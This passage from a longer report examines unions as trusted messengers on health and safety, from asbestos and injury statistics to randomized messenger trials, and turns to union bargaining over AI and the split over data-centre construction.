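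The union contributed its records and members who were willing to talk to doctors, though it did not discover the danger itself. Its journal had carried a story about the non-cancerous risks of asbestos in 1930, according to a lawyer's history, Schachtman Law's *Selikoff Timeline & Asbestos Litigation History (Revised)*. As the collaboration grew, Selikoff addressed the union's convention in 1967, and his group followed all 17,800 members across North America from that year to 1976. The Insulators Union's *Updating the Selikoff Insulator Cohort mortality information* reports at least 429 lung cancer deaths among them, more than four times the expected risk. The union is still adding death certificates to the files, partly to check the common belief that the disease is disappearing from the trade.

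Unions later donated to a research fund in Selikoff's name, according to *Ethical thinking in occupational and environmental medicine*. The findings rested mainly on counting death certificates, so these close ties are less reason for caution than if the findings had rested on his judgement alone.

### Quebec's asbestos miners

About 5,000 Quebec asbestos miners went on strike in 1949, and The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Asbestos Strike* lists action on dust among their demands, along with pay and a pension. In the 1970s the CSN, one of the province's union federations, brought in Selikoff's team to examine miners at Thetford Mines. The miners struck again in 1975, and AVAQ, an association of Quebec asbestos victims, says that strike played a major role in keeping the province's exposure limit roughly in line with those of its neighbours.

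In the 1980s a recession and an international campaign for a ban threatened the mines, and the unions sided with the companies. In 1984 they joined the mine owners and the Canadian and Quebec governments in setting up the Asbestos Institute, later the Chrysotile Institute, to find new markets in developing countries. The institute argued that people could use chrysotile, or white asbestos, safely if they controlled the dust. AVAQ cites analyses that put the remaining risk at about two cancers per 1,000 workers at a limit of one fibre per cubic centimetre of air, and about two per 10,000 at a tenth of that limit. Even these figures hold only if someone is measuring the air, which was unlikely on many of the building sites where the exported asbestos ended up.

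The unions' own international confederation supported a ban. Socialist Project's *Working-Class Solidarity or Colonial Complicity?* (2010), a hostile but detailed article, describes a visit by campaigners against the asbestos trade. Only one Quebec federation agreed to meet them, and a lobbyist from the Chrysotile Institute sat in. The institute's president was a former head of the FTQ, another Quebec federation.

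In March 2011 the CSN dropped a "safe use" policy on asbestos that dated from 1997. Canadian HR Reporter's *Stance changed after World Health Organization report* says the federation had first reviewed the latest epidemiological research. Its president said asbestos "sows death", according to IndustriALL, a global union federation. By then the industry was bankrupt, so the decision did the CSN much less harm than it would have in 1997. The FTQ still saw the end of mining as a political betrayal. FTQ's *Drames humains pour les travailleurs du chrysotile* (2012) calls politicians accomplices in it and demands help for 290 members whose unemployment benefits had run out.

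The insulators' union could put health first more easily than the miners' unions could, because an insulator can wrap a pipe in glass fibre and keep his trade, while an asbestos miner has nothing else to mine. Both groups could demand less dust, but only the insulators could accept a ban without losing their living. Insulators were also seeing their own colleagues die, while much of the later harm from Quebec's exports fell on foreign workers with no vote in a Quebec union. Accountability to members therefore made the insulators' union reliable on asbestos and helped to make the miners' unions unreliable. Early promises of pensions and retraining might have made the miners' unions more willing to listen. Building trades unions face a milder version of this choice over data centres.

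### The right to know

Unlike the insulators, many American workers in the 1970s did not know the name of what they were breathing, because containers often carried only a trade name or a code. In 1977 men at a pesticide plant in Lathrop, California, talked to each other and realised that few of them had recently fathered children. They and their union pressed for tests, which found that many had very few sperm or none. The cause was DBCP, a chemical that kills worms in soil. Researchers working for its makers, Dow and Shell, had reported in 1961 that it shrank the testicles of rats. The men did not know about this finding, and the companies had not checked them for similar effects.

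Coalitions of unions, doctors and environmental groups campaigned for a legal right to know what was in chemical drums. In January 1981 Philadelphia passed one of the first local laws requiring companies to disclose toxic substances to residents as well as workers. The same month the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, proposed a national labelling rule, but the new Reagan administration withdrew it within weeks. The campaigners turned to the states, and by the middle of the decade well over a dozen had passed such laws. Many chemical companies then came to prefer a single federal rule to differing state laws.

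OSHA's Hazard Communication Standard of 1983 required labels, training and a data sheet for each hazardous chemical, but it covered only manufacturing and was meant to override state laws. The United Steelworkers and others sued, and in 1985 a federal appeals court told OSHA to reconsider leaving out other industries and narrowed what companies could withhold as trade secrets. OSHA extended the standard to nearly all private employers in 1987. In 1986, after the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Congress also gave people living near chemical plants a right to information about those plants.

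The unions had won access to the information, but when researchers tested workers on the data sheets in the early 1990s, the workers understood only about 60 percent of the health and safety content. Chemists had mostly written the sheets with lawyers in mind, so a union safety officer who could explain them was still useful.

### Do unions reduce injuries?

The most cited British estimate, from injury statistics, of whether unions make work safer on average comes from Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*. They used a 1990 survey that for the first time recorded both injuries and safety arrangements at individual workplaces. They sorted 432 private factories into eight groups, ranging from those where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee to those where managers consulted nobody, and adjusted for size, industry, region and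 workforce.

One study estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees in workplaces where managers handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee. Government bodies and unions claimed from this that union safety committees halve injuries. But workplaces whose committees had no union-chosen members had 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000 than those where managers acted alone, so even at face value the figures were stronger evidence for committees than for unions.

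The estimates were also fragile. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce them from the same survey and found 5.1 injuries per 1,000 where managers acted alone and 4.5 with union-chosen committees, a gap that could easily be chance. The original model had 42 variables for 432 factories, and some categories contained only a handful of factories, so small differences in how factories were classified changed the results a lot. When they merged all forms of consultation into one group, they found 2.9 injuries per 1,000 with consultation and 3.4 without, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. They concluded only that employers should not leave safety to managers alone. *The Union Effect*, by the TUC, Britain's union federation, still presents the 1995 study as evidence for unions,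 which have an interest in the larger estimate of their effect.

The American evidence on coal mines is better. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) combined regulators' injury reports with energy department records of which mines had a union, covering 2,645 underground bituminous coal mines from 1993 to 2010. She compared union and non-union mines in the same quarter and district, adjusting for size, age, productivity, mining method, and past injuries and penalties.

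| Type of injury | Union mines compared with similar non-union mines |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 65% fewer (plausible range 29% to 83%) |
| Traumatic injuries, such as fractures, amputations and burns | 24% fewer (plausible range 14% to 32%) |
| All reported injuries | 15% more |
| Non-traumatic injuries, such as strains | 35% more |

Union mines have fewer deaths than non-union mines but more reported back injuries. The most likely explanation is that union miners report more of their injuries. A death is hard to hide, but a miner who fears for his job may not report a back injury. Suppose that 100 miners at a non-union mine hurt their backs and 50 report it, while 80 do so at a similar union mine and 64 report it. The union mine is safer, but its official injury count is 28 percent higher. Union members might also exaggerate some claims. Nursing homes provide more direct evidence of better reporting.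 *Collective voices, healthier outcomes*, a review of research on American healthcare unions, cites a finding that homes were 31 percentage points more likely to submit injury data to OSHA within two years of unionising.

Workers in dangerous places have more reason to organise, which would make unions look worse than they are. Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions tend to be in accident-prone workplaces and to reduce injuries there. Union miners may also be more experienced or better paid, which would have the opposite effect, and Morantz could not adjust for that. Morantz also followed 164 mines that gained or lost a union. Deaths were still about 62 percent lower in the union periods, but the gap in traumatic injuries shrank to about 10 percent and could be due to chance. Morantz gives this comparison little weight because about half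 of these mines had gone through an upheaval, such as a change of owner, at around the same time.

*Labor Unions and Workplace Safety* (Li, Rohlin and Singleton, 2022) compares workplaces where a union barely won a recognition vote with those where it barely lost, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. It finds no detectable effect on the average accident rate, although rates fell among workplaces that were already fairly safe. Its accident measure probably suffers from the reporting problem. Only about half of the unions that win a vote ever get a first contract, so the results are better evidence about newly recognised unions than about established ones.

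Deaths are harder to hide than injuries, and Zoorob (2018) compared workplace deaths across the 50 states from 1992 to 2016. He estimated that "right to work" laws, which forbid contracts requiring all workers to pay union fees, had raised these deaths by 14.2 percent by reducing union membership. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of similar mines, because states that pass such laws differ from others in many ways.

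Unions probably prevented deaths in American coal mines after the early 1990s. The evidence for ordinary factories and offices is much less clear.

### Information, time, experts and the power to stop work

Legal rights to information do little if nobody uses them. American law lets workers in any covered workplace, with or without a union, ask for an OSHA inspection and send a representative to accompany the inspector. In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang studied 31,052 workplaces that voted on whether to unionize. Before the vote, union representatives attended on average 2 percent of inspections. Narrow union wins raised that share by about 7 percentage points and also increased inspections, citations and penalties.

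Using the rights takes time, and someone has to pay for it. British regulations have given union safety representatives paid time off for their duties and training since 1978. In Morantz's data, unionization was associated with about 30 percent fewer traumatic injuries in the largest quarter of mines and no reduction in the smallest half. She suggests that unions in small mines may struggle to maintain a safety committee and accompany every inspector. The reduction also appeared only in the late 1990s. One union official told her that it can take a generation to train enough experienced miners to teach newcomers.

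The unions in Norway and New York both relied on outside experts for work they could not have done alone. But outside expertise was not enough in Quebec, where the CSN had worked with Selikoff's team a decade before the unions helped found the Asbestos Institute. Members' livelihoods influenced the unions' position more than the quality of the advice did.

A warning can take effect immediately when the people giving it have the power to stop work. Under a contract with the coal operators, a mine's union safety committee can shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. Norwegian law similarly lets an elected safety delegate halt work that puts lives in immediate danger. A committee that closes a section for no good reason loses its own members pay and goodwill, which should discourage false alarms. But these powers, like the Keck nurses' memo, don't reach beyond the employer's workplace.

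## Experiments on who delivers the message

Injury records can show that unionised coal mines have fewer deaths, but not whether miners take a warning more seriously because it comes from their union. To test that, researchers have to give similar people the same message and the same services, and randomly assign who delivers the message. Most of the trials that come close to this design are in health. In several of them, the people who heard from a trusted messenger also got something extra, such as treatment on the spot, and the effect of the extra could easily be mistaken for the effect of the messenger.

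### Black men and their doctors in Oakland

One of the cleanest tests, reported in *Does Diversity Matter for Health?* (Alsan, Garrick and Graziani, 2019), took place in Oakland, California, in the autumn and winter of 2017–18. The researchers recruited 1,374 men, mostly in Black barbershops, and gave them coupons for a free health check at a clinic that opened on 11 Saturdays. About half came, and 637 Black men completed the study. A computer randomly assigned each man to one of 14 male doctors, six Black and eight white or Asian American.

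Each man first saw his doctor's name and photograph on a tablet and chose from a list of services: blood pressure, body mass index, diabetes and cholesterol checks, and then a flu vaccination. He could change his choices after meeting the doctor. All the doctors offered the same services and had instructions to encourage every man to accept them.

The doctor's race made no difference to what men chose on the tablet, but it made a large difference after they met the doctor, mainly for services that involved a needle or a finger prick. Among men who met a non-Black doctor, 36 percent accepted the cholesterol test and 42 percent the diabetes test. With a Black doctor, acceptance was 26 percentage points higher for cholesterol, 20 points higher for diabetes and 10 points higher for the flu vaccination. Non-Black doctors did persuade some men to have a blood pressure check, with acceptance rising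 from 56 to 72 percent after the meeting, but acceptance of the cholesterol test barely changed. Black doctors also did better on blood pressure and body mass index, but those gaps could be due to chance. Because there were so few doctors, Alsan and colleagues tested whether the gaps could be due to chance by calculating what they would have been under each of the 3,003 ways of picking six doctors out of 14.

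Since the services were identical, the difference must come from the doctors. The six Black doctors could have had some other advantage, such as a better bedside manner, but patients rated both groups of doctors equally highly. The 12 men from other backgrounds who came to the clinic were also less likely to accept the invasive services from a Black doctor. That is a very small sample, but it suggests that the difference came from the match between doctor and patient rather than general skill. Men with Black doctors were also about 10 percentage points more likely to bring up other matters with them.

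Alsan and colleagues estimate that Black doctors could close 19 percent of the gap in deaths from heart disease and stroke between Black and white men. This assumes that men who test positive get the recommended treatment and stick to it, which the trial did not track. Offering men $10 also raised the share who chose the flu vaccination on the tablet by 30 percentage points, from about 20 percent. But around a quarter of the men who had turned down both the vaccination and the money agreed to be vaccinated after meeting a Black doctor.

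### Barbers, pharmacists and blood pressure

*Effectiveness of a Barber-Based Intervention for Improving Hypertension Control in Black Men* (Victor, Ravenell and colleagues, 2011) reports a randomized trial that used barbers as messengers in 17 Black-owned barbershops in Dallas County, Texas. Barbers in nine shops offered blood pressure checks with haircuts and urged men with high readings to see a doctor. Customers of the other eight shops got standard pamphlets. After ten months, the share of men with high blood pressure who had it under control had risen 8.8 percentage points more in the shops with active barbers (plausible range 0.8 to 16.9). Average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, fell by only 2.5 mm Hg more in those shops, a difference that could be due to chance.

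The barbers could send men to a doctor, but the doctors rarely increased the men's medication. *Multilevel Interventions Demonstrate Mixed Effectiveness for Improving Blood Pressure Outcomes*, a review, describes an analysis of a barber programme in which blood pressure improved among men whose barbers referred them to a hypertension specialist, but not among those sent to a primary care physician. Trusted messengers have limited effect when the people they refer get little help.

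Victor, Lynch and colleagues (2018), in *A Cluster-Randomized Trial of Blood-Pressure Reduction in Black Barbershops*, brought treatment into the shop. They enrolled 319 Black men with systolic pressure of at least 140 mm Hg from 52 barbershops in Los Angeles County. In 28 shops, barbers encouraged customers to meet a specially trained pharmacist, who came to the shop, prescribed drugs under an agreement with the men's doctors and monitored the results. In the other 24, barbers encouraged healthier habits and doctor's appointments. After six months, average systolic pressure had fallen by 27.0 mm Hg in the pharmacist group and by 9.3 in the other. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the reduction was 21.6 mm Hg greater in the pharmacist group.

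Barbers promoted health in both groups of this trial, so the 21.6 mm Hg difference measures what the pharmacists added, although people often cite the trial as proof of what a trusted messenger can do. The barbers seem to have done fairly little. They checked blood pressure in only six of the 28 pharmacist shops, while the pharmacists saw each man seven times on average. By the end, every man in the pharmacist group was taking blood pressure drugs, compared with 63 percent in the other group. The difference may also be somewhat too high, because 128 eligible men in the pharmacist shops declined to join, compared with 43 in the others, and those who did join may have been unusually willing to take pills.

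The barbershop may still have helped the pharmacists succeed. Victor and colleagues note that pharmacist programmes in ordinary health settings had lowered blood pressure by about 7 mm Hg on average in men with similar readings. That is a third of the Los Angeles effect, though few of those men were Black. Customers had been going to the same shop for about ten years, usually every two weeks, which made it easy to keep appointments. But no group in either trial saw a pharmacist without a barber, so nobody knows how much of the gain depended on the setting.

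### Church leaders in Tanzania

Circumcision lowers a man's risk of catching HIV from women, and Tanzania's health ministry offers it free. Around Lake Victoria, where most people are Christian, many churchgoers regarded it as a Muslim practice and suspected the government of trying to convert them. Nurses are badly placed to answer that objection. *Educating religious leaders to promote uptake of male circumcision in Tanzania* (Downs, Mwakisole and colleagues, 2017) tested whether pastors could.

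The researchers grouped 16 villages into pairs that the ministry's campaign would reach at the same time, then tossed a coin to choose one village from each pair. All 16 villages got the same clinic, public meetings, dramas and broadcasts. In the chosen villages, church leaders also attended a one-day seminar on the medical, religious and tribal sides of the question, taught jointly by a pastor and a clinician. The researchers then met the leaders every two weeks until the campaign left. The 1,194 leaders who took part each decided what to tell their own congregations.

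The campaign circumcised 52.8 percent of men and boys in the villages with trained leaders and 29.5 percent in the other villages. Of those who came forward, 31 percent in the first group said they had heard about it in church, compared with fewer than 1 percent in the second.

The size of this effect depends heavily on one village, Nzera, where the recorded rate was 99.1 percent. That rate cannot be right, because the researchers divided by a 2012 census figure that included boys under ten, whom the campaign did not treat, and about a fifth of males in the region were already circumcised. People from elsewhere probably came to the clinic, or the village had grown. Without Nzera and its partner village, the totals are 43 percent in the trained villages and 26 percent in the others, which is still a big difference. The trained villages did better in five of the eight pairs, about the same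 in two and worse in one.

An influential church leader in Nzera had preached that the campaign was the work of foreign devil worshippers who stole foreskins for profit. The village invited the leader to watch the clinic at work, including the burning of the foreskins, and the leader then preached in favour of the campaign until it ended. In Kano, by contrast, the federal government had kept its main critics off the committee that tested the polio vaccine. One conversion proves little, but Lupia and McCubbins's model would predict it when a doubtful listener can check whether a speaker's claim is true.

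This trial comes closer than the Los Angeles one to isolating the messenger's effect, because the medical service was the same everywhere. But congregations in the trained villages also heard more about circumcision, including religious arguments that the ministry's broadcasts probably did not make. To separate the pastor's effect from that of the content, the researchers would have needed a third set of villages where an outsider gave the same talks.

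### Voters, union members and their cues

Political scientists have mostly studied whether people know a group's position and how they use that knowledge. In November 1988, Californians voted on five competing ballot measures on insurance reform. Campaigners spent more than $80 million, most of it from insurers, who channelled money through organisations with consumer-friendly names. *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (Lupia, 1994) used an exit poll to compare voters who could say what the measures would do with voters who could not.

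Voters who knew little about the measures but knew the insurance industry's position on them voted within about 2.5 percentage points of well-informed voters on all five measures. Voters who knew neither the details nor the industry's position differed from the well-informed by up to 49 points. Knowing the industry's position helped even though most voters did not trust the insurers, because an opponent's endorsement is also informative.

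The result has two problems. The poll's scoring counted a blank answer as a correct "no", so people who skipped questions could look knowledgeable. Scoring only the answers people gave preserves the pattern but widens the gap between the well-informed and those relying on the cue to 3–8 points. More importantly, Lupia did not randomly assign voters to learn the industry's position. Those who had found it out, despite the misleading names, may already have been shrewder or more interested.

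Insurers are also an easy case, because almost anyone can guess what an insurance company wants from insurance law. In *Heuristic Projection*, David Broockman, Aaron Kaufman and Gabriel Lenz tested harder cases in three studies, using real interest groups and people's own representatives. When a group that opposed a voter's views rated the voter's representative highly, voters often assumed that the group, and therefore the representative, agreed with them, and they approved of the representative more. The rating left them worse informed than if they had not seen it. This matters for AI because many of the organisations that comment on it are new, and a name containing "safety" or "responsible" reveals little about who funds them.

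Union members usually know their union's position, and *Informed Preferences?* (Sung Eun Kim and Yotam Margalit, 2017) examined whether that position influences American workers' views on trade agreements. Union members might oppose trade more than other workers because of what the union tells them, or because workers who already oppose it are more likely to join. To separate these explanations, Kim and Margalit used the fact that some workers can opt out of the union at their workplace and others cannot. They concluded that self-selection explained at most a quarter of the difference. They also found that members' views moved with the union's when the car workers' union dropped its opposition to a trade deal with South Korea.

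This study is not randomised either, and the governments had renegotiated the car provisions before the union changed its position, so some members may have been reacting to a better deal. Still, the change of position is good evidence that unions influence what members think. It also fits the prediction that trusted groups move opinion whether or not they are right, since both positions are unlikely to have served members well unless the deal had changed enough to justify the switch.

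### Speakers on AI risk

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 vary who speaks about AI, and none appears to have used a union official or a member of the clergy. The nearest one with results compares scientists and journalists. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 American adults to read either nothing or a short text about AI and the environment. The text was either favourable (AI can cut energy use in buildings) or unfavourable (AI may use as much electricity as a whole country), and it cited either a scientist's work or a news report.

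Readers then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. People who had read nothing gave it about 9.

| Text | Change when the source was a scientist | Change when the source was a news report |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Unfavourable | −28.4 | −30.4 |

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the content of the message mattered a great deal, but its source hardly mattered. The source detectably affected only one of the many outcomes measured, a preference for refrigerators with AI, and with that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result.

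A union's voice might still matter, since the texts were nearly identical and neither source had any tie to the reader. In Oakland, too, a doctor's photograph on a tablet changed nothing, and the difference appeared only once doctor and patient talked. Online experiments that change only the label on a paragraph probably miss most of the effect a familiar person can have in conversation.

One experiment does include AI companies. Zhang (2026), in *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, showed 635 Chinese adults a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science commentator or an AI. The published data set contains the raw answers on trust, credibility and fear, but the analysis is left to a separate manuscript. With only about 106 people per source, the experiment could reliably detect only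 fairly large differences between sources.

Other recent studies do not vary the speaker. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested AI risk messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children were the themes most likely to mobilise them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. This is useful to campaigners, but the themes that mobilise people may not be the most accurate guide to what they should fear.

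*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median attendee put the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70 percent. Among attendees who knew little beforehand, 60 percent raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20 percent lowered it. The difference could mean the newcomers learned something the experts already knew, or that newcomers are easier to persuade. A survey of people's estimates can't distinguish these explanations, and people who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public.

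### Counting agreement and counting understanding

Nearly all of these studies measured what people did or what they agreed with. In Oakland, some men believed that flu vaccination makes people ill, and Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black doctors were better at correcting such beliefs. The doctors' notes often record that a man refused at first and agreed after counselling, but nobody tested what the men knew when they left. Some may have learned what a cholesterol test is for, while others may have agreed because they liked the doctor. In Tanzania, church leaders told interviewers that they understood circumcision better after the seminar, but the researchers did not question the congregations. This may not matter much for a health campaign, since the tests were useful whether or not the men understood them.

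Studies that did measure knowledge show that it can rise without improving behaviour or health. Downs and colleagues describe an earlier trial in the same region of Tanzania that taught adolescents about sexual health. Their knowledge improved, but their behaviour did not, and neither did rates of HIV or pregnancy. In *A randomised controlled trial of the impact of structured written and verbal advice by community pharmacists*, patients with high blood pressure who got both written and spoken advice knew more about their condition six months later than those who got only spoken advice, but the two groups ended up with about the same blood pressure.

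Uptake and understanding are therefore poor measures of each other. The distinction matters most when the speaker may be wrong. Suppose researchers test two speakers on members of a home-care union, using one true and one false statement about a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In this example, whose numbers are invented, half the members believe each statement beforehand.

| Speaker | Believe the true statement afterwards | Believe the false statement afterwards |
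|---|---|---|
| A union officer they trust | 80% | 75% |
| A pharmacist they have never met | 65% | 45% |

A trial that used only the true statement would show the officer to be twice as effective as the pharmacist, with a gain of 30 points against 15. But the officer persuaded more people while informing fewer, because members who heard the officer can hardly tell true statements from false ones, and those who heard the pharmacist have become somewhat better at it. Parents in Kano were in much the same position as the officer's listeners when a physician they trusted told them that the polio vaccine caused infertility.

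Lupia and McCubbins built this distinction into a laboratory game that Lupia describes in his 2004 lecture. A player heard an adviser say "heads" or "tails", then predicted a coin toss, earning a dollar for each correct prediction. Hidden die rolls determined whether the adviser knew the answer and whether he earned money from the player's success or failure. The researchers knew how each coin had landed, so they could count separately how often players followed the advice and how often they were right. When the adviser faced a large enough penalty for lying, or a high enough chance of being checked, players both followed the advice and predicted well. In other rounds, as the theory predicted, they followed it without doing better.

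Lupia and McCubbins also tested persuasion outside the laboratory. They told some of their 1,464 survey respondents that a well-known talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed spending on new prisons, and mentioned no host to the rest. The hosts' influence depended on whether respondents thought the host was knowledgeable and usually agreed with them. The experiment shows which speakers can persuade people, but not which ones inform them, because there is no agreed right answer on prison spending.

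Lupia defines a voter as competent if she makes the choice she would have made with more information. By that standard, a member who follows a reliable union does not need to pass a knowledge test. But someone has to check that the union is reliable by finding members who have studied the question and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion as the union. A member helping to decide how an AI model should behave also needs to know the options and the likely drawbacks of each, which she cannot learn from an endorsement.

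*The disclosure dilemma* (2025) reports an experiment that measured how much 1,500 people retained from public health messages. Telling readers at the start that AI had written the message cut what they retained by 17 percent, so a label on the source can affect learning as well as trust. A union could run a similar experiment fairly easily in its own training on AI. It could randomly assign branches to hear the same material from either an officer or an outside expert, then ask members a month later what the software does, how often it fails and what they would lose by refusing it.

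## What unions are doing about AI

Current bargaining over AI largely began with Hollywood's screenwriters, who went on strike for 148 days in 2023. According to Carpenter's *6 major takeaways from Hollywood writers' new WGA contract*, the settlement barred studios from treating a chatbot's output as a writer's work or forcing writers to use a chatbot. It also required studios to disclose when material they gave writers came from AI.

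The writers' 2026 contract keeps these protections and extends them to training data. A company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must now notify the Writers Guild in writing, according to the guild's summary for members. The guild can ask to discuss the licence, including payment for writers, but the rule doesn't let it veto the deal. The rule is fairly unusual because most AI clauses govern how an employer uses a system, not what the system is trained on.

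AI clauses have spread beyond film. *It's in Your Contract*, from the Communications Workers of America, counts 58 newsroom contracts with language on AI. The clauses vary in strength. An agreement at Eastern Illinois University, which AFT (2026) reprints in a toolkit for members, rules out layoffs of union-represented staff because of generative AI. Harvard rejected its union's proposed clause, and Harvard's *Memo of Understanding on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lets the university use AI "in its sole discretion" and lets the union raise concerns at a committee. Clauses can matter even when management ignores them at first. Journalists at Politico won an arbitration case after managers introduced AI tools without following the contract.

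Much of what unions write about AI is for negotiators. The CWA shares its bargaining toolkit with staff and local leaders, and the teachers' toolkit collects wording that other branches have won. These toolkits help branch officers decide what to demand, but they are less useful to a member who wants to know how a particular system works and when it fails. The nurses' union explained this for staffing software.

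### What one agreement requires

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer and hospital operator, reached an agreement on AI in August 2025 with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of its staff. Kochan, Kelly and Minster watched the negotiations and published the agreement's text in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026).

Kaiser's firmest duty is to notify the union of any new AI that it will use to monitor productivity or performance. That covers software that times a technician's tasks but may not cover a tool that drafts clinical notes. Local rules on notice and bargaining still apply to changes that affect jobs. Disputes over whether Kaiser gave notice must go through the local contract's procedure, not the national one.

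Union and management consult through a task force with five members from each side. It discusses projects that affect two or more of Kaiser's regional markets, and either side can raise concerns about AI in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline. The task force can recommend changes, but Kaiser does not have to accept them or explain a refusal.

The agreement does not ban any particular use of AI. Its main limit is that AI must complement professional judgement, "with human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate". The phrase "as appropriate" is open to interpretation. A nurse might think it appropriate to overrule an alert at the bedside, while a manager might think a monthly review is enough.

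The task force identifies what training staff need, but Kaiser's own departments write the courses. Kaiser also has more than 3,500 teams of frontline staff and managers who meet to improve their department's work. These teams are to get training in proposing uses for new technology, and a database is meant to let others see their ideas.

At Kaiser, managers explain planned systems to the union's representatives, who help decide what the workforce hears, and staff pass ideas back through their teams. The task force can bring in academics and other experts. But the agreement does not require Kaiser to disclose how often a system is wrong, or place any duties on the companies that sell the software. Union members of the task force would have to know to ask for error rates, and Kaiser could decline.

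The hardest argument was over when workers should be involved. The unions wanted to take part from the moment someone defines the problem that AI is supposed to solve. Managers objected that some plans were confidential and that many different people at Kaiser make technology decisions. In the final text, employee input "may include" identifying problems, which doesn't guarantee workers a role at that stage. Early involvement matters because Norway's data stewards found there was little left to influence once an employer had bought a finished package.

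Kochan and colleagues call the agreement a landmark, but they are sympathetic observers. Kochan has studied Kaiser's partnership with its unions since 1997 and presented both sides with a framework for involving workers before the talks. He and his colleagues describe how the two sides reached the agreement but say little about whether it works, because it was too early to know. They also describe the pay negotiations that followed as the most bitter in the partnership's 29 years, which probably did not help the agreement.

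### Rights elsewhere

The Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE), the country's largest union, asks its branches to seek more information than the Kaiser unions obtained. CUPE's *Bargaining strong collective agreements for the digital age* recommends clauses that require an annual list of the digital technology in use and the personal data it collects, advance notice of any new technology, and systems that are "transparent and explainable". These are bargaining goals, and employers need not agree to them.

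In parts of Europe, workers have such rights without winning them contract by contract. German employees can elect a works council, which has a say over technology that monitors staff. Since 2021, when a works council has to assess AI, German law has treated an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. This addresses the weakness in the Kaiser agreement, because the expert works for the council and knows which questions to ask. Kochan and colleagues report that unions in Norway, Finland, Germany and Spain have negotiated national or sector-wide agreements on AI.

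### The split over data centres

American unions broadly agree that employers should bargain over AI, but they disagree about the data centres that run it. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) cites union officials who say data centres account for at least 40 percent of the hours that building trades members work around Columbus, Ohio, and at least half at the electricians' branch for the Washington area. A boilermakers' branch in Pennsylvania that had recruited no apprentices for four years was assembling a class of more than 200. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026) notes that data centres make up only 2.3 percent of construction spending nationally, so the gains matter far more to some branches than to others.

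North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a federation of 14 construction unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI in March 2026. OpenAI promised to support the federation's apprenticeship charity. They also agreed to work together on policy and "project entitlement", meaning permission to build (NABTU, 2026). A month later the federation announced a labour agreement for a data-centre campus in Michigan that OpenAI and Oracle are developing, with more than 2,500 construction jobs.

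In September several of these unions joined OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone and others in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the alliance wants to help states write standards for data centres and, in return, prevent moratoriums on building them. Its members include the insulators' union, whose death records helped show that asbestos killed.

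The unions provide local people in work clothes who will speak for a project at a hostile council meeting, which is support the companies cannot easily buy. They have lobbied against bans, and Levy reports that they also opposed a proposal in Illinois to make data centres supply their own energy and an end to Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres.

Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' union, defended the alliance by arguing that if his union backed a moratorium, "the data centers would still be getting built". That argument was more convincing in May than it is now. By December, five states had suspended approvals and some 700 cities and counties had passed bans or pauses, according to Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026). Don Slaiman, an official of the Washington electricians, makes a stronger version of the argument, saying that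 the work will move to states with weaker unions, but this too depends on how many states remain willing to accept it.

Some members have doubts too. Labor Notes interviewed workers from nine branches that build data centres, and many worried about their electricity bills, poor training for apprentices, or their union becoming a local pariah. Two workers used false names because their officers do not want members to criticise the projects in public. Nine branches are a small sample, and the magazine sides with rank-and-file critics of union leaderships, but a union that discourages criticism makes it harder to find out what its members think.

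Other unions want to slow data center construction. National Nurses United endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a national moratorium. The flight attendants' union wants a slowdown but had not formally endorsed the bill by June. In August the public employees' union AFSCME resolved that its branches should consider supporting state and local moratoriums to allow time to assess the effects (*Data Centers*, 2026). An article by Stephen Lerner, reprinted by Portside as *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), urged the whole labor movement to join local opposition.

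The AFL-CIO, the federation to which most of these unions belong, settled its official position at its convention in June 2026. Its *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026) demands that American union labour build, run and maintain data centres. It also calls for laws that make the centres conserve energy and water and pay a fair share of the costs, and it leaves the question of fair taxes to each state. It neither supports nor opposes a moratorium. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, said the resolution fell short.

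This resolution is best understood as a compromise between unions with opposing interests. That is a reasonable way to run a federation, but it makes the resolution a poor guide for a member who wants to know whether a data centre will raise her bills. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), told reporters in May that her union did not support a moratorium and was deferring to the AFL-CIO. The AFT's nearly two million teachers and other members therefore got a position strongly influenced by the needs of electricians and plumbers.

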